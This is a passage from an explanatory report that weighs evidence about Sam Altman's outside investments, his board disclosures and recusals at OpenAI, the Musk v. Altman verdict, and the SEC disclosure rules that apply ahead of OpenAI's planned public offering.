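The best evidence that Altman did disclose his interests is Zilis's testimony that the board knew about his Helion stake. *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (Mathews, 2023) also includes a general defense from an OpenAI spokeswoman, who said in December 2023 that Altman "maintains transparency with the board about his occasional investments" and followed a process for managing conflicts. Her statement was in the present tense and came a month after his removal, when most of the old board had gone, so it does not establish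 what the earlier directors knew.

"Occasional" was also an understatement. The University of Michigan's endowment put $75 million into Altman's fourth Hydrazine fund that year. It had also invested in OpenAI and the Startup Fund, so an OpenAI investor was backing the chief executive's private fund. It is unclear whether the directors knew about this.

### Hoffman, D'Angelo and "full disclosure"

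The Journal compared Altman's position with how OpenAI had handled two other directors. Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI, left the board in 2023 over the appearance of a conflict of interest. He had also co-founded Inflection, a rival AI lab. In messages from October 2022 that Heath published, Sutskever wrote that he felt betrayed by Hoffman's decision to co-found Inflection. Altman called it an "uncareful decision" but said Hoffman was "generally a good board member" who had supported OpenAI when nobody else would.

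Altman was less patient with D'Angelo, whose company, Quora, makes Poe, an app for using chatbots from several AI companies, including OpenAI. In April 2023, Toner testified, Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should probably step down. This surprised her because the directors had recently agreed that a conflict was unacceptable if a director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced language models, and Poe used other companies' models. When she pointed this out, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing communication problems inside the company.

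Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first. She later learned that Altman had never tried to resolve the supposed problem and had complained only that Poe used models from Anthropic, a competitor. She inferred that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had become more active in overseeing them. But Altman could reasonably have worried about a director whose company promoted a rival's models.

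The test Toner described would not have ruled out Altman's own holdings in power companies or Reddit. Hoffman's case is therefore a poor comparison to Altman's, because Hoffman's company competed directly with OpenAI. D'Angelo's case is closer, since Quora did business with OpenAI, as several of Altman's companies later did. The main difference is that the board knew about Quora's chatbot app, Poe, and could argue about it, while some directors felt they did not know what Altman owned.

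In the summer of 2023, Altman told The Information that an executive should avoid direct conflicts with the company he runs and "disclose everything". He later wrote that the answer to a conflict was "full disclosure", with the decision left to the board. By that standard he did fairly well on Helion, though he had vouched for the deal himself. By Toner's account, he failed with the Startup Fund. With D'Angelo, he took the question to the board but treated a conflict everyone already knew about as grounds for D'Angelo to leave.

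The rest of the portfolio is harder to judge. In a 2025 deposition, Altman was asked which of his Y Combinator investments had done business with OpenAI. He said that he couldn't give a complete list from memory and that "our conflicts committee keeps track of all this". He presumably meant the audit committee, which OpenAI created only after his return, so the directors who removed him couldn't have relied on it.

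Toner and McCauley have both now testified under oath that they lost trust in Altman. Their testimony is good evidence of that, but weaker evidence of what he withheld, because a director who never heard about a stake may not know what he told her colleagues. Both also gave up their seats in the dispute. The Journal's sources on the wider portfolio are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many directors shared the concern or how strongly they felt it. For the Startup Fund, at least, the emails that followed D'Angelo's dinner should be better evidence, since they would show what Altman told the board and how long he took to answer.

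## OpenAI's answers, and how courts and officials have tested them

OpenAI has defended Altman in much the same way since 2024. It says he tells the board what he owns, a committee of independent directors reviews any conflict, he steps aside from the deals concerned, and the board decides. When the Journal published its first investigation, Altman declined through a spokesperson to comment on possible conflicts, but OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, told the newspaper that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments". Taylor added that a "fully independent audit committee" reviewed all potential conflicts involving directors and officers, Quartz reported.

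Taylor repeated the point under oath on 11 May 2026, when OpenAI called him as its first witness in Musk v. Altman. *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026) reported that he called Altman "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies. Taylor joined the board when Altman returned in November 2023, so he should know what Altman has disclosed since then, but he can't vouch for what earlier directors knew. He has a reason to defend a system his own board set up, but he might gain if Altman left. *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line* (Jin and Clark, 2026) reported that some shareholders had floated Taylor as a possible successor.

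Taylor was describing openness with the board, and the public has learned much less. The new board strengthened OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy after Altman's return, but Jin and Clark wrote in April 2026 that it had never disclosed the details. So outsiders can't tell whether Altman must report every holding or only those in companies that deal with OpenAI, or whether the audit committee can block a deal or only advise on it.

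OpenAI publicly disclosed one conflict as it arose. At the end of its announcement of the Reddit partnership, OpenAI (2024) said that Altman was a Reddit shareholder, that its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had led the deal, and that its "independent Board of Directors" had approved it. Altman sits on the board, so "independent" presumably refers to the other directors. The disclosure did not give the size of his stake.

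### How far Altman's recusals reached

Altman testified on 12 May that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what that meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. He had given the jury a broader description earlier that day, saying, according to Lopatto and Field, that he was recused from any related-party transaction (a deal between a company and one of its insiders or an insider's other business) and let the companies' boards decide.

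The definition Altman gave Molo covers only the end of a deal. Before a board can vote, somebody has to suggest the supplier, persuade colleagues to take it seriously and negotiate a price. Altman did some of that work in the two best-documented cases. He proposed the Helion deal and vouched for it, and he joined the Reddit negotiations. Reuters reported that he told the court the Reddit arrangement, which left the final terms to the board, was a "well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

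He has a point about the law. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, generally protects a deal with an insider if the other directors know the important facts and approve it in good faith. It does not require the insider to stay out of every earlier conversation. But a deal that meets that test can still cost the company more than it should.

The main objection to a narrow recusal is that employees still have to bargain against their chief executive's interests. Someone at OpenAI must press Helion or Reddit for a lower price, knowing that the person who controls promotions would gain from a higher one. That could affect the negotiation even if Altman said nothing. According to the Journal, the employees who avoided the internal channel about Helion were worried about a lawsuit, which is different from fearing Altman.

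Directors who vote on a deal's final terms also can't always tell whether OpenAI could have paid less. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dataset is worth $250 million to OpenAI and that a hard bargainer could get it for $170 million, but the negotiators settle for $200 million. The directors approve the deal because it is worth $50 million more than it costs. They have no way of knowing that a tougher negotiation would have saved another $30 million.

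Recusal from one supplier also leaves an executive free to deal with its competitors. Altman acknowledged that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and until March 2026 he did so while chairing Helion. If he had rejected or lost interest in another power company, Helion might have benefited without his taking part in any discussion about Helion. A recusal broad enough to prevent this would have excluded him from a large part of his job.

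OpenAI has good replies to much of this. Shivon Zilis testified that the directors knew about Altman's interest in Helion. If so, they could discount his enthusiasm. An executive who has spent years around an industry may also spot a useful supplier before others do, and the company could lose a lot by forbidding him to mention it.

Altman also said he was not alone in the Reddit talks, and OpenAI had a business reason to make the deal. *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Taylor testified the deal was done to avoid litigation, which fits with Altman's testimony. The board wanted Altman in the talks for his background knowledge, which presumably came from the same ties that gave him a conflict, namely his years on Reddit's board and a brief spell running the company in 2014.

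OpenAI's best evidence that its process works is its refusal to invest in Helion. If staff had been too intimidated to criticize the proposal, or decision-makers too deferential to reject it, OpenAI would probably have invested the $500 million. But one refusal doesn't establish that the process works every time, and OpenAI did agree to a deal for rights to buy Helion's electricity.

It is also somewhat unclear how early the directors heard of Altman's proposals. Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), a summary of the Journal's April article, describes some employees and board members as "unaware of or uncomfortable with" the Helion and Stoke Space ideas. If a director learned late about either proposal, that would be hard to reconcile with Taylor's word "proactive". But the description doesn't specify whether the directors, the employees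 or both were unaware of the ideas, so it doesn't establish that Altman kept any director uninformed.

### Letters from Congress and ten states

Two groups of officials took up the issue while the trial was under way. On 8 May James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about an investigation into nonprofits whose money goes into startups. Comer wanted to know whether such investments artificially raise the value of companies in which a nonprofit's leaders hold shares. The House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for two things by 22 May:

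- a briefing from its chief legal officer, general counsel or another officer with oversight of the audit committee
- all documents and communications since 2015 about the audit committee, along with every current and past conflicts policy for directors and officers

Taken literally, the request for documents would include the audit committee's reviews of individual deals, which would be far more informative than the policy alone. But the letter is not a subpoena. The deadline passed in May, and neither OpenAI nor the House committee appears to have published a reply.

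Comer's letter adds little evidence of its own. Five of its nine footnotes cite Jin and Clark's April article, and Wegmann and colleagues reported that the state attorneys general also relied on the Journal's reporting in their letter. The two letters are therefore mostly not independent sources.

Comer also stated the Journal's claims more strongly than the Journal had. Jin and Clark wrote that Altman's potential conflicts "contributed" to his removal, but Comer wrote that the board had asked him to step down "due to" how little it knew about his investments. Comer also stated as fact that missing disclosures had made it impossible to judge how Altman might gain, while the Journal said only that some directors felt this way. The former directors' testimony supports the Journal's more cautious wording. Comer described the proposed $500 million investment in Helion but did not mention that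 OpenAI had turned it down.

The letter cites a Reuters report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed at the trial that he holds stakes in two startups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund. If Altman stepped aside from a deal with one of those startups and left it to Brockman, the executive handling it would still have a conflict of interest. Brockman's conflict is less worrying than Altman's because he also owns nearly $30 billion of OpenAI and would lose money if it overpaid.

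The second letter is dated 12 May, the day Altman testified. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine others asked Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company sold shares to the public. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". They also argued that his lack of direct equity gave him only a limited interest in OpenAI's financial results.

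Reuters lists the ten states as Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia. The Journal named only six, perhaps because the other four signed after it saw its copy.

The attorneys general cited state pensions as the basis for their interest. Many funds automatically buy every company in a stock index, so state pension funds would become "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares once it joined the indexes, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). The funds couldn't easily avoid the stock if they distrusted OpenAI's chief executive. That is a reasonable argument for full disclosure, whether or not the accusation of self-dealing is fair.

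They wanted OpenAI to disclose all of Altman's direct and indirect investments in companies that do or might do business with it, according to Columbia Gorge News. They also asked for every transaction involving such a company in which he had sought OpenAI's participation, including those the board rejected, and for the board's specific findings about his candor in 2023. A list of rejected proposals would be especially useful because it would show how often OpenAI turns its chief executive down. The Helion refusal is the only clear example so far. The SEC declined to comment on the letter.

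OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that two state attorneys general oversee the work of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those two, from California and Delaware, are not among the ten who signed.

All eleven officials behind the two letters are Republicans, and the letters arrived during a lawsuit against OpenAI by Musk, one of its main competitors. Musk founded the AI company xAI, which his rocket company SpaceX has since acquired. Comer supported Musk's work at the Department of Government Efficiency in 2025, which included targeting nonprofits accused of fraud. Wegmann and colleagues noted that Musk's critics accuse him and other rivals of trying to turn regulators against OpenAI.

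They reported no evidence that Musk prompted either letter, though, and party loyalty doesn't explain much, since Altman is also an ally of President Trump. SpaceX faced a similar request nearly a week before the attorneys general wrote, when SOC Investment Group asked the SEC to look carefully at the company's filings because of concerns about its financial figures.

### The verdict

On 18 May a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have decided otherwise, but she agreed. She dismissed the case, rejecting Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

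A statute of limitations sets how long a person can wait before suing. The limits for Musk's claims were two to three years, KTVU reported, and he sued in August 2024. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explained that the jury evidently believed he had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not rule on the allegations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

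OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury made no finding about Musk's motives. Musk wrote that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves. The jury didn't find that they had, and its verdict neither clears Altman of self-dealing nor holds him responsible for it.

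Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled whether Helion or Reddit got too good a deal. Musk's case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. Molo used Altman's outside stakes to support that argument, but the jury probably could have decided it without judging the terms of either deal. Both agreements date from 2024, so a finding that Musk waited too long to challenge much older conduct has little bearing on them.

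The trial's more lasting contribution is its evidence. Altman's lawyers complained in a brief that the cross-examination was "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. Gonzalez Rogers reminded the jurors that "lawyers' questions are not evidence", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Molo's charge that Altman had an "obvious conflict" over Reddit therefore proves nothing by itself. Altman's sworn answers about what he did and the list of his holdings are evidence regardless of who won.

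Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested he would struggle there, because when the time limit for suing expired is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a trial court's factual findings.

### The delayed share sale

OpenAI will have to disclose more about these deals when it sells shares to the public, though probably less than the attorneys general want. An SEC rule, Item 404 of Regulation S-K, requires a company to describe any transaction above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest. It must also describe how it reviews and approves such transactions, so OpenAI would have to publish at least an outline of its conflicts policy.

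But the rule generally excludes an interest that comes only from owning less than 10% of the other company. Altman owns about a third of Helion, far above that limit. His stakes in Reddit, Stripe and Cerebras were below it, so OpenAI might be able to leave those deals out. The rule also covers only about the past three financial years. An S-1 filed in 2027 would cover the first Helion agreement, signed in 2024, but one filed in 2028 might not.

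The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, says OpenAI filed to go public in June 2026. A company can submit a draft S-1 to the SEC confidentially and publish it as late as 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. If OpenAI filed that way, the SEC may already be asking about Altman's investments without the public knowing.

The wait has also grown longer. In September Altman ruled out a share sale in 2026, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", Garfinkle reported. He did not mention the questions about his investments. A month later, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) quoted him telling Vanity Fair that OpenAI was "not in a rush".

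In the same interview, Altman called his decision to take no direct equity in OpenAI a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing". In 2023 he had presented that decision as a reason to trust him. If OpenAI gives him shares before the offering, it will have to report those in the S-1 as well.
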